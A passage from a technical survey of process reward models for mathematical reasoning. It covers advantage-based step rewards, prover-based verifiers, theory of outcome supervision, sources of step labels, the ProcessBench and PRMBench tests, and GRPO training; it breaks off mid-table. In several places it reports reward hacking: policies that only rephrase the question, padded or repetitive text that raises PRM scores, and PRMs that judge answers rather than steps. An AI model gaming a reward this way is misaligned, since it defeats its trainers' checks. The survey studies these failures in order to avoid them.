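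Values can violate it even when all solutions are equally long. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* with a two-step problem. The first step chooses between two routes and earns nothing. On route B the second step earns 1 if done well and 0 if done badly, and on route C it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to take B and do it well. But under a reference policy that finishes both routes badly, B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2, so the values favor C.

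| Plan | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B, done well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Route C, done well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes summed values takes route C and loses a third of the achievable reward. The value of choosing C already includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would earn there, and the sum adds the second step's reward to it. The advantage of the second step subtracts that 1/2, so the total is correct.

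Jia and colleagues prove that this holds for every problem and every reference policy. Let π be the policy in training, μ the reference policy, and J a policy's expected true reward. The expected sum of μ's advantages along π's solutions equals J(π) − J(μ). J(μ) does not depend on π, so maximizing the sum over π also maximizes J(π). With a learned estimate of the advantages, the possible loss grows with the estimation error and the number of steps. Accurate advantages can therefore serve as process rewards without changing the goal, but values have no such guarantee.

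### Measuring progress with a second policy

A reward that leaves the goal unchanged may also leave training no faster. Setlur and colleagues set out to find advantages that help. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict how much a step changes the chance of success of a second policy, which they call the prover. The effective reward for writing step a after text s is

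Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Q^π is the chance that π, the policy being trained, succeeds after the step. A^μ is the step's advantage under the prover μ, and α is the weight given to A^μ.

Using the policy as its own prover scales the average update without changing its direction. Q^π and A^π differ only by the chance of success before the step. This chance is the same for every step the policy might take next, so it acts as a baseline and does not affect the average update. Adding α · A^π to Q^π therefore multiplies the average update by 1 + α.

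Using a different prover changes the direction of the average update, but only because the update credits each step with its own A^μ and none of the later ones. If the trainer also credited each step with all the later advantages, the sum would telescope to the final result minus a baseline, and the average update would again match training on outcomes. So the extra information comes with some bias toward steps that help the prover. The result of Jia and colleagues covers policies that maximize the total advantage over a whole solution, but it does not guarantee that this update moves toward such a policy.

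The prover's chance of success has to depend on which candidate step the policy takes. A very weak prover fails whatever the policy has written, and a very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere, so in both cases every advantage is close to zero. If the policy merely restates the question, a strong prover's chance of success stays as high as before. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as rewards instead of its advantages, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

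They recommend a prover that makes K attempts from each point and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the prover can recognize a success, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For example, if the policy would succeed 5% of the time after one step and 15% after another, the prover would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^K after the first and 1 − 0.85^K after the second.

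| Attempts by the prover (K) | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.478 | 0.293 |
| 32 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.188 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Four attempts nearly triple the gap, and 128 eliminate it. Contrast between steps isn't sufficient, however, because a prover could have it and still prefer the wrong steps. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement for an idealized update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's candidate steps, and falls if those advantages conflict with the policy's own. A prover can be weaker than the policy and still have advantages that vary widely across steps without conflicting with the policy's.

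The first test of the idea was a toy task in which a policy must produce a hidden sequence of tokens and earns a reward only for the complete sequence. A well-chosen prover made learning about ten times as sample-efficient as with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. The search experiments used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions after each step and extends only those. Ranking partial solutions by value alone can discard useful steps. In one of the paper's illustrations, this ranking keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising position, and discards a step that raises the chance by 0.20 from a worse position. Adding the prover's advantage to the value makes the second step more likely to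 be kept.

Beam search with PAVs was 8% to 10% more accurate than picking the best of 128 complete solutions with an ORM. It also used less computation, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the abstract, or 5 to 10 in the main comparison in the body of the paper. Part of this gain comes from the search itself, because the ORM only ranked finished solutions. Beam search with values alone is a fairer comparison, and beam search with PAVs matched it with about an eighth of the computation. Using PAVs only to rank finished solutions gained about 4% over the ORM.

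A prover with four attempts did better than one with two or 32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter policy than the policy itself was.

In reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies trained with PAVs ended more than 7% more accurate than those trained on outcome rewards alone, and they matched those policies' accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the policies overtook it within a few updates. The policies trained with PAVs also kept more variety in their attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter policy trained with PAVs solved more problems than the model it had started from, while the one trained on outcomes solved fewer.

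These are good results for step rewards in training, where earlier evidence was weak, but they come from one family of models and one benchmark. The prover also needs known answers to produce its training data, so the method makes better use of answer checking but still depends on it.

### How much outcome data can teach

If a designer can derive step scores from outcomes, human step labels may contain less extra information than they seem to. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues makes a version of this precise. Suppose somebody has collected n complete solutions, each labeled only with its total reward. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the one whose sums best match the totals. It then treats those fitted rewards as if they were real step labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in judging any policy π satisfies

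|J_fit(π) − J(π)| ≲ √( H³ · C(π) · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and J_fit(π) is the same quantity computed from the fitted rewards. H is the number of steps, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The learner needs on the order of H³ · C(π) · log(|ℛ|/δ) / ε² labeled solutions to reduce the error to ε. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of solutions needed by eight, if everything else stays the same.

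C(π) expresses the coverage assumption. For each situation and next step, we divide how often π reaches that situation and takes that step by how often the policy that produced the data did. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If π takes a step that never appears in the data, C(π) is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Surprisingly, the result depends on the ratio for single steps, whereas a simpler analysis would compare the frequencies of complete solutions. Suppose that, independently at each of 20 steps, π chooses one option twice as often as it appears in the data. The ratio is 2 for a single step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the complete solution. Jia and colleagues show that outcome data need only the smaller kind of coverage, although earlier researchers expected them to need the larger kind. Known results for step-labeled data depend on the same quantity, so in this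 sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in H.

This works even though a fitted reward could be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next and still match the total. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same situation. If the total error before that point varied from one solution to another, some combination of beginnings and endings would produce a wrong total, which would show up in the data. So in situations that appear often in the data, the total error before that point and the total error after it must each be nearly constant across solutions. Adding up the errors over a whole solution then leaves only a small error.

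In discussing training on preferences, Jia and colleagues mention a difficulty with applying this argument to language models. If the situation is the entire text so far, two solutions never reach the same situation again once they diverge. Covering single steps then amounts to covering complete solutions, and C(π) can be extremely large. The bounds for outcome data and step data remain comparable, but both may be of little practical use.

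Polynomial factors can also be large. When Jia and colleagues adapted one existing algorithm to outcome data, its bound required H³ times as many examples, or 27,000 times as many for 30 steps. They suspect that this gap comes from their main lemma, and they leave the gap's exact size open. The theorem is therefore compatible with the controlled experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which step labels did better at every training set size. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such difference in performance probably reflects limitations of algorithms, which their theorem permits but does not establish.

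The theorem is also limited to the number of labeled solutions. It assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, however much computation that takes.

Exploration is a separate problem, because the theorem starts from a fixed collection of solutions, whereas reinforcement learning has to find good ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome feedback is again almost as good as step feedback when a single fixed mix of data could cover every policy the learner might try. Without that condition, outcome feedback can require far more attempts. The paper constructs a two-step problem with a d-dimensional reward that takes roughly d² attempts to solve with step feedback, but a number exponential in d with outcome feedback. It also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely,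 because the learner may get stuck where its attempts reveal nothing new. The paper's own algorithm fits rewards and values together.

The assumption about rewards matters most for the dispute over process supervision. Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome label is the sum of the true step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. If the designer cares about reasoning, a final-answer check is not such a sum. Human step labels would penalize the faulty algebra in solution B from the earlier example, but the check gives the solution full marks, and more data from the same check would not correct that. Because the theorem assumes that both kinds of label report the same reward, it does not address the claim behind many arguments for step labels, which is that they report a better one.

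Outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps when sound steps and right answers mostly coincide. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, so training reinforces careful checking if it helps the model predict the outcome. With 3,200 outcome-labeled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, ahead of every trained PRM in the comparison. The model could already reason at length before this training, so the outcome labels probably drew out an existing skill.

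### Step scores that multiply to the outcome

Another approach builds the link to the outcome into the reward model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call theirs conditional reward modeling. For each step t the model predicts h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at this step, given that it has not done so before. The probability that the whole solution of T steps is correct is then

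S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). For predictions of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05, S is 0.838. The three rewards are −0.020, −0.105 and −0.051, and they add up to the logarithm of 0.838. No reward is ever above zero, so extra lines cannot raise the total.

Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores, but they trained each score on its own label. Here training adjusts the product, S(T), raising it for solutions with correct answers and lowering it for the others. Another loss term trains the model to locate the first error in each failed solution. This training should make scores comparable between problems. In a pooled ranking of solutions to different MATH questions, correct solutions ranked nearer the top than they did under two other PRMs.

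The model needed some step labels to beat majority voting. With none, it picked a correct answer from 128 attempts on 38.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 44.8% for majority voting. Using a tenth of the labels raised this to 47.6%, and using all of them raised it to 56.6%. In this setup, outcome labels alone did not teach the model to divide credit usefully among steps.

With full labels, conditional reward modeling was only slightly better than other PRMs at choosing among finished solutions. An ordinary PRM scored 54.6% in the same test, and the best competing PRM scored 55.8%. In beam search with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 samples, conditional reward modeling reached 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the next best method.

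The clearest difference appeared in reinforcement learning without an answer check. Under an ordinary PRM, the policy's reward climbed while its text became repetitive and its accuracy dropped. Under conditional rewards, training stayed stable and the policy reached 77.8% on the MATH problems, slightly above the 76.2% from training on the answer check alone. The gain on the 2024 AIME was larger, from 30.0% to 43.3%, but that exam has only 30 questions, and adding the answer check to the conditional rewards lowered the result to 33.3%, which suggests a good deal of noise. The training without an answer check used no stored answers, but its reward model had been trained on solutions that did have them.

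Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimum of an original reward, but this gives less protection here than usual because, without an answer check, there is no separate original reward. The step rewards add up to log S(T), the reward model's own prediction, so a policy that maximizes them raises that prediction. Whether its answers also become correct depends on how accurate the predictions are.

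Each factor in the formula is also at most 1, so S can never rise, as the value in the table at the start of this section does when it goes from 0.30 to 1.00. A mistake that the policy later repairs was by definition recoverable and should not lower S much, but the reward model has to score the mistake before the repair happens. In two case studies from the same paper, the score drops at the first error and stays low, which is correct only if the policy never recovers.

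Zhang, Shan and colleagues also trained the method on exam questions in biology, business, health, history and physics. When used to choose among 64 attempts, the method scored from 0.7 points below the best competing method in health to 4.1 points above it in physics. These questions are multiple-choice, so success again means matching a stored answer.

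## Obtaining step labels and testing the resulting model

After deciding what a step's score should mean, a designer needs examples of good and bad steps. People can label steps, but this is expensive. Cheaper methods sample completions from each step, use a language model to label the steps, or infer step scores from final answers, and each introduces a different kind of error. Best-of-N, the usual test of a finished PRM, may not reveal these errors.

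### Human marking

Annotators usually mark steps up to the first mistake, much as they did for PRM800K, the set of 800,000 labels from Lightman's team.

Human step labels are least reliable on hard problems, where a designer most needs them, because even experts find those solutions difficult to mark. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to build *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 marked solutions. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. The team kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on the first error, and discarded about 30% of solutions. Among those it kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

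The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues describes one way to reduce the cost of labeling, a method called ActPRM that asks annotators only about steps where the automatic signals are uncertain.

### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, a language model called the completer reads the solution up to and including that step and finishes it N times. A program compares each final answer with the stored one. The results give two possible labels:

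hard label = 1 if at least one completion is right, otherwise 0

soft label = number of right completions / N

Suppose the completer starts from the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7 in the fraction problem, and 3 of its 8 completions reach the correct answer, 14. Two of them correct the error, and the third doubles 7 without justification, as solution B did. The step is wrong, but its hard label is 1 ("correct") and its soft label is 0.375.

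More completions make the soft label more precise but can make the hard label worse. If each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, the hard label is "correct" with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, for four completions and 57% for eight. On hard problems, completions from a sound step may also succeed only 10% of the time, and the hard label from eight completions is then "wrong" in 43% of cases. Completions can't be used to distinguish these two steps, because they measure the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

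Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the labels matched these marks 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more completions, which the team attributes to wrong steps being labeled correct. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of completions grew, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally. The labels were much worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions, so the 86% may not hold for new problems.

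The resulting PRM was better at choosing solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and containing solutions by models like those being tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

Sampling costs less than hiring experts but still takes a lot of computation. Labeling 860,000 solutions of six steps each, with eight completions per step, takes about 41 million completions. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce this number with a binary search called OmegaPRM. It samples completions from the midpoint of a solution with a wrong answer. If any completion reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of sampling instead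 of 16. OmegaPRM also stores the completions and starts new searches from them, favoring wrong completions from points where most others succeeded. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from sampling at every step.

The search assumes that no completion recovers from an error. In the fraction example, the three successes would make it skip the faulty line and look for the mistake in later lines. Luo and colleagues removed questions that were very easy or very hard for their model to limit such cases.

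"Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision" reports that OmegaPRM raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from a plain majority vote over 64 attempts, which reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them by scores from PRMs trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd labels added at most 0.4.

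### Judge labels and consensus

A language model can also judge the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 72-billion-parameter model each problem and solution and asked it to analyze the paragraphs in order, recalculate where necessary and stop at the first error. The prompt contained no stored answer, so this procedure could in principle label legal advice or a research plan, which Monte Carlo labeling could not do because it needs an answer to compare each completion with.

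Judges tend to be too lenient. When Zheng's team tested the same 72-billion-parameter model on Olympiad problems, it accepted 92.6% of the error-free solutions but found the first error in only 38.7% of the flawed ones.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only when the judge and the completions agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Agreement is informative because the methods fail for different reasons. A judge misses errors that sound plausible, while completions give misleading labels when later work repairs an error or when a problem is very hard. The filter still needs stored answers because one of its two checks uses Monte Carlo labels.

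Hard and soft labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did much better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Luo and colleagues, who did not use such a filter, had found that soft labels worked better. Their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. A plausible explanation is that soft labels limit the damage from lucky completions, but once a judge has removed many of those cases, they mostly add noise by giving sound steps low scores on difficult problems. This does not explain why Zhang's team saw little difference before filtering.

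### Implicit rewards

The least laborious method uses no step labels at all. Yuan and colleagues proposed it in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), and Cui and colleagues built it into a reinforcement learning method called PRIME (2025). The reward for writing token yₜ after problem x and the earlier tokens y₍<t₎ is

rₜ = β · log [ π_φ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

π_φ is a language model that serves as the reward model, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. Adding up the token rewards gives a score for the whole solution. Training raises this total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others, just as for an ORM. Afterwards, the sum over the tokens in a step serves as that step's reward. For example, if π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.4 and π_ref gives it 0.2, the reward is β · log 2, or about 0.035 when β is 0.05.

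The log ratio comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls such rewards implicit and notes that they are simpler to implement but leave more for the learning method to infer. PRIME keeps updating π_φ during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest rollouts and the answer-check results.

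Only the total reward depends directly on the outcome, so the credit may go to the wrong steps. Zhang's team tested two such PRMs, called EurusPRM, by using their rewards to judge whether each step was correct. The PRMs were poor at finding errors and rejected more than half of the sound grade-school solutions. PRIME instead uses the rewards for training, and this test does not show how useful they are for that.

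### Comparing the sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They measured error finding on ProcessBench, which contains solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. The model under test must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is

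F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A model that accepts everything has b = 100% but scores zero. The final score averages F1 over four sets of problems.

The second test was best-of-8 on seven sets of mathematics and science questions, using the product of the step scores.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
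|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, by Zhang's team | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| None (majority vote) | | | 66.2% |

Training on human labels gave the best error finding with the fewest samples. The judge's labels and Zhang's Monte Carlo labels allow the cleanest comparison because they cover the same solutions. PRM800K covers different problems and solutions, so its lead may not come entirely from human judgment.

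The Monte Carlo PRM scored higher than the human-trained one on grade-school problems, 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8, while the human-trained PRM scored 44.3. It accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions in that set, which is consistent with completions often having failed from correct steps on hard training problems.

On best-of-8, the three main sources ranked in reverse order, but the differences were small. The Monte Carlo PRM led the human-trained one by one point, and about two thirds of that lead came from the Minerva Math test set. The source of the labels greatly affected how well the PRMs found errors but barely affected how well they chose answers. Every PRM was worse at choosing answers than a simple vote.

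### How best-of-N can hide an answer checker

Best-of-N tests only whether the chosen solution has the right answer. Among the right-answer solutions that Zheng's annotators read, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that rejects these flawed solutions doesn't score any higher on best-of-N for doing so, and it can score lower if it then picks a wrong-answer solution whose error it overlooks. A PRM that ignores the reasoning and judges whether the final answer looks right doesn't lose points this way.

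Zhang and colleagues found signs that many PRMs work in the second way. They measured how often each PRM located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Averaged over the four problem sets, the public Math-Shepherd model located it 13.9% of the time and the human-trained PRM 38.2%. Across the label sources, PRMs that did better on this test did worse on best-of-8.

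Several public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM, gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so these PRMs often ranked solutions by their answers.

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking by this score worked best for such PRMs, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The public Math-Shepherd model was an exception, scoring 64.1% on best-of-8 with the last score and 64.5% with the minimum.

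The team then used consensus labels to train the models it released. The 7-billion-parameter version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, ahead of majority voting on all seven sets. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. An ORM of the same size scored 68.9% on best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. Two models can therefore choose answers almost equally well even when one scores twice as high at finding errors.

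### Testing for particular kinds of error

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) test which kinds of mistake a PRM misses, something ProcessBench does not show. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified flaw, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. Another category tests whether the PRM accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

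The PRM has to classify every step, including those after the first error. The PRM's score combines its F1 on correct steps with its F1 on incorrect ones. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8.

Many PRMs accepted nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, classified 95.5% of correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of wrong ones. Redundancy and circular reasoning were especially hard to detect. The large Qwen PRM scored 54.6 on those two categories but 73.9 on ordinary errors of fact and logic. A redundant step is easy to miss because it is still correct. The same weakness allowed the padding that Gao and colleagues saw in training.

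Song and colleagues also ran best-of-8 with seven PRMs and found almost no relation between the PRMs' best-of-8 accuracy and their PRMBench scores (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but chose more correct answers than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Seven models are too few to establish that the two measures are unrelated, but the result agrees with Zhang's. The attempts came from QwQ, a different policy from the one in Zhang's main tests, and this time every PRM beat majority voting by more than 16 points. Whether a PRM beats majority voting therefore depends heavily on which policy produced the solutions.

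### PRMs that reason before scoring

A generative PRM can redo a calculation in writing before it judges the step. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training one with 7 billion parameters.

One process reward model (PRM) was first trained to imitate a larger model's analyses of steps from PRM800K, using only those whose verdict matched the human label. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of its own analyses, one with a right verdict and one with a wrong one. By default, it averages its verdicts over ten analyses of each step.

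| Model | Method | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | Human labels | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| R-PRM, 7B | Human labels, written analysis | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Consensus labels | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Consensus labels | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 61.9 | 66.8 |
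| o1-mini | Prompted judge, written analysis | 87.9 | 68.8 |

R-PRM scored 13.9 points higher on ProcessBench than the ordinary PRM trained on the same human labels. The R-PRM paper gives the gap as 11.9 because its table lists the ordinary PRM's average as 58.5. Part of the gain probably comes from the larger model that wrote the first analyses. R-PRM was stricter than the Qwen PRM of the same size. On Olympiad problems, it located 60.2% of the errors, against the Qwen PRM's 55.7%, but accepted only 67.8% of the sound solutions, against 85.5%.

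The analyses take a lot of computation. Ranking eight attempts of eight steps each requires 640 written analyses, while an ordinary PRM reads each attempt once. When She and colleagues used R-PRM to guide a search that chose among eight candidates for every step, average accuracy on six test sets was 49.4%, compared with 46.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and 48.0% for a majority vote over eight solutions, which needs no PRM. Well over half of the lead over the Qwen PRM came from four questions in a 40-question competition.

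Other PRMs also reason before scoring. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, ThinkPRM uses only a limited number of step labels to train a model to write long verifications, and GenPRM writes reasoning or program code to check each step.

Newer methods do not all beat the Qwen models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the highest overall ProcessBench score in its comparison. The paper's own method beat it on the MATH portion, and a PRM trained on automatically assigned pseudo-labels did very badly. The outcome-trained model from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which also reasons before judging, scored 85.2, higher than the Qwen models. o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, scored 87.9. Current reasoning models are much stronger than o1-mini, so prompting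 one of them is probably the better way to find errors in mathematics when cost doesn't matter. A small trained PRM is more attractive for scoring millions of steps during training.

### A test procedure

Designers should first test whether a new PRM can locate errors. ProcessBench is an easy place to start, but its solutions come from 2024 models, so designers should also have experts mark a few hundred solutions from the policy that the PRM will score. They should report accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately, because a PRM that misses errors can have the same F1 score as one that rejects good work. They should also report accuracy separately for solutions with right answers but wrong steps, since an answer checker does worst on these.

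The second test compares best-of-N with a majority vote over the same attempts, and with an ORM if one is available. Before the test, the designer should use other problems to choose the rule for combining step scores, because changing this rule alone roughly doubled the PRM's accuracy in *ToolComp*. The test also needs many problems. At 87% accuracy, a result on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the gap between human and Monte Carlo labels on best-of-8. If the lowest score usually falls on the last step, the PRM may be checking answers rather than steps.

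The third test repeats the first two with a stronger policy. When Wang and colleagues used their PRM to choose among a 7-billion-parameter policy's solutions to MATH problems, it beat majority voting by 37.3% to 35.1%. After they trained the policy with that PRM, majority voting did better, by 42.3% to 41.1%. Stronger policies may also write longer solutions, and *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found that a Qwen PRM became less reliable as solutions went on. Tree search guided by that PRM did not significantly improve on best-of-N, despite using more compute.

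The last test is whether the model works in a new subject. With attempts from a 72-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting on five of the seven test sets. But on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects, it reached 76.4% and majority voting reached 84.9%. In subjects without checkable answers, such as legal advice, there are no matching answers to count as votes and no program to score the chosen response. The designer has to rely on the first test, with experts who can recognize a bad step.

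## Training a policy by reinforcement learning on step rewards

Step rewards have ruined some training runs and greatly improved others. Most of the successful runs also used an answer check or some other measure of the final result.

### From step scores to advantages

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO for step scores. A PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group. The trainer normalizes the scores and gives each token the sum from its own step to the end:

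A(i, j) = sum over k ≥ j of [ r(i, k) − mean(r) ] / std(r)

Here r(i, k) is the score of step k in rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in the group. The table applies this to solutions A and C of the earlier fraction problem, treated as a group of two.

| Step | Score in A | Advantage in A | Score in C | Advantage in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | +2.48 | 0.98 | −2.48 |
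| 2 | 0.97 | +1.83 | 0.10 | −3.13 |
| 3 | 0.96 | +1.21 | 0.30 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 0.97 | +0.62 | | |

An outcome reward would give every token +1 in A and −1 in C. The step scores put the largest penalty on C's second line, where the error is. C's first line is correct but still gets −2.48, because the sum includes everything after it. The same line gets +2.48 in A, so the two updates roughly cancel.

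A simpler design credits each step only with its own normalized score, which would be +0.65 for C's first line and −1.85 for its second. A sound step is then not penalized for a later mistake, but it also gets no credit for making later success possible. Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers address this by scoring how much a step changes the chance of success.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

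Step scores are useful in GRPO mainly because they can differ between rollouts with the same outcome. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is 10% when p is 0.25 and 66% when p is 0.05. When all the rollouts fail, their outcome rewards are identical and give the policy no direction. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remains, and Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that this can undo earlier learning on hard prompts.

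Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in every rollout on 45.6% of MATH prompts. After one pass through the data, the share was still 39.9%. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, it fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model did little better. When every rollout fails, a PRM could still score a rollout that set up the right equation higher than one that misread the question.

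### DeepSeek's two results

Researchers at DeepSeek have published evidence for and against training on step scores. In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, once on outcome scores and once on step scores, and the step scores gave better results on both benchmarks. This evidence is modest because it comes from one small model. Both versions also used learned reward models, so the experiment did not compare step scores with checking the answers directly.

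*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the larger project a year later, abandoned PRMs. The team first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. They used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model learned to check its work and try other approaches without being specifically rewarded for it.

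Guo and colleagues give three reasons for dropping PRMs. General reasoning does not divide cleanly into steps. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Finally, they regard reward hacking as inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM to counter it takes compute and complicates the process. Shao's team had found that such retraining of its own reward models helped considerably, especially the first time.

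Guo and colleagues still consider PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search. They give no measurements from the failed attempt and caution that it does not rule out step rewards.

R1 shows that a policy can learn to reason without step rewards if a reliable check exists and the policy already succeeds often enough. R1-Zero used groups of 16 rollouts, and at a success rate of 15.6%, a group of that size contains at least one success 93% of the time. The small model in *VeriGate* had far less to learn from. Guo's team also reports that in its early runs, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME.

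The result is much less informative about tasks without a reliable check. Guo and colleagues trusted rule-based checks and comparisons of short answers with a stored answer, but they had no equally dependable reward for writing. They trained the final R1 model partly on learned preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

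Even in mathematics, the outcome reward did not cover some qualities of the reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. R1's training added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward scores the reasoning itself, but by counting words instead of using a learned model.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

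Adding up step scores encourages the padding that Gao and colleagues saw. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues describe a different problem with summing, which can happen even when the PRM scores each step reasonably. Suppose a rollout begins with three sensible lines of planning and then gets the solution wrong. The scores below are invented, and bad steps get negative numbers.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
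|---|---|---|---|
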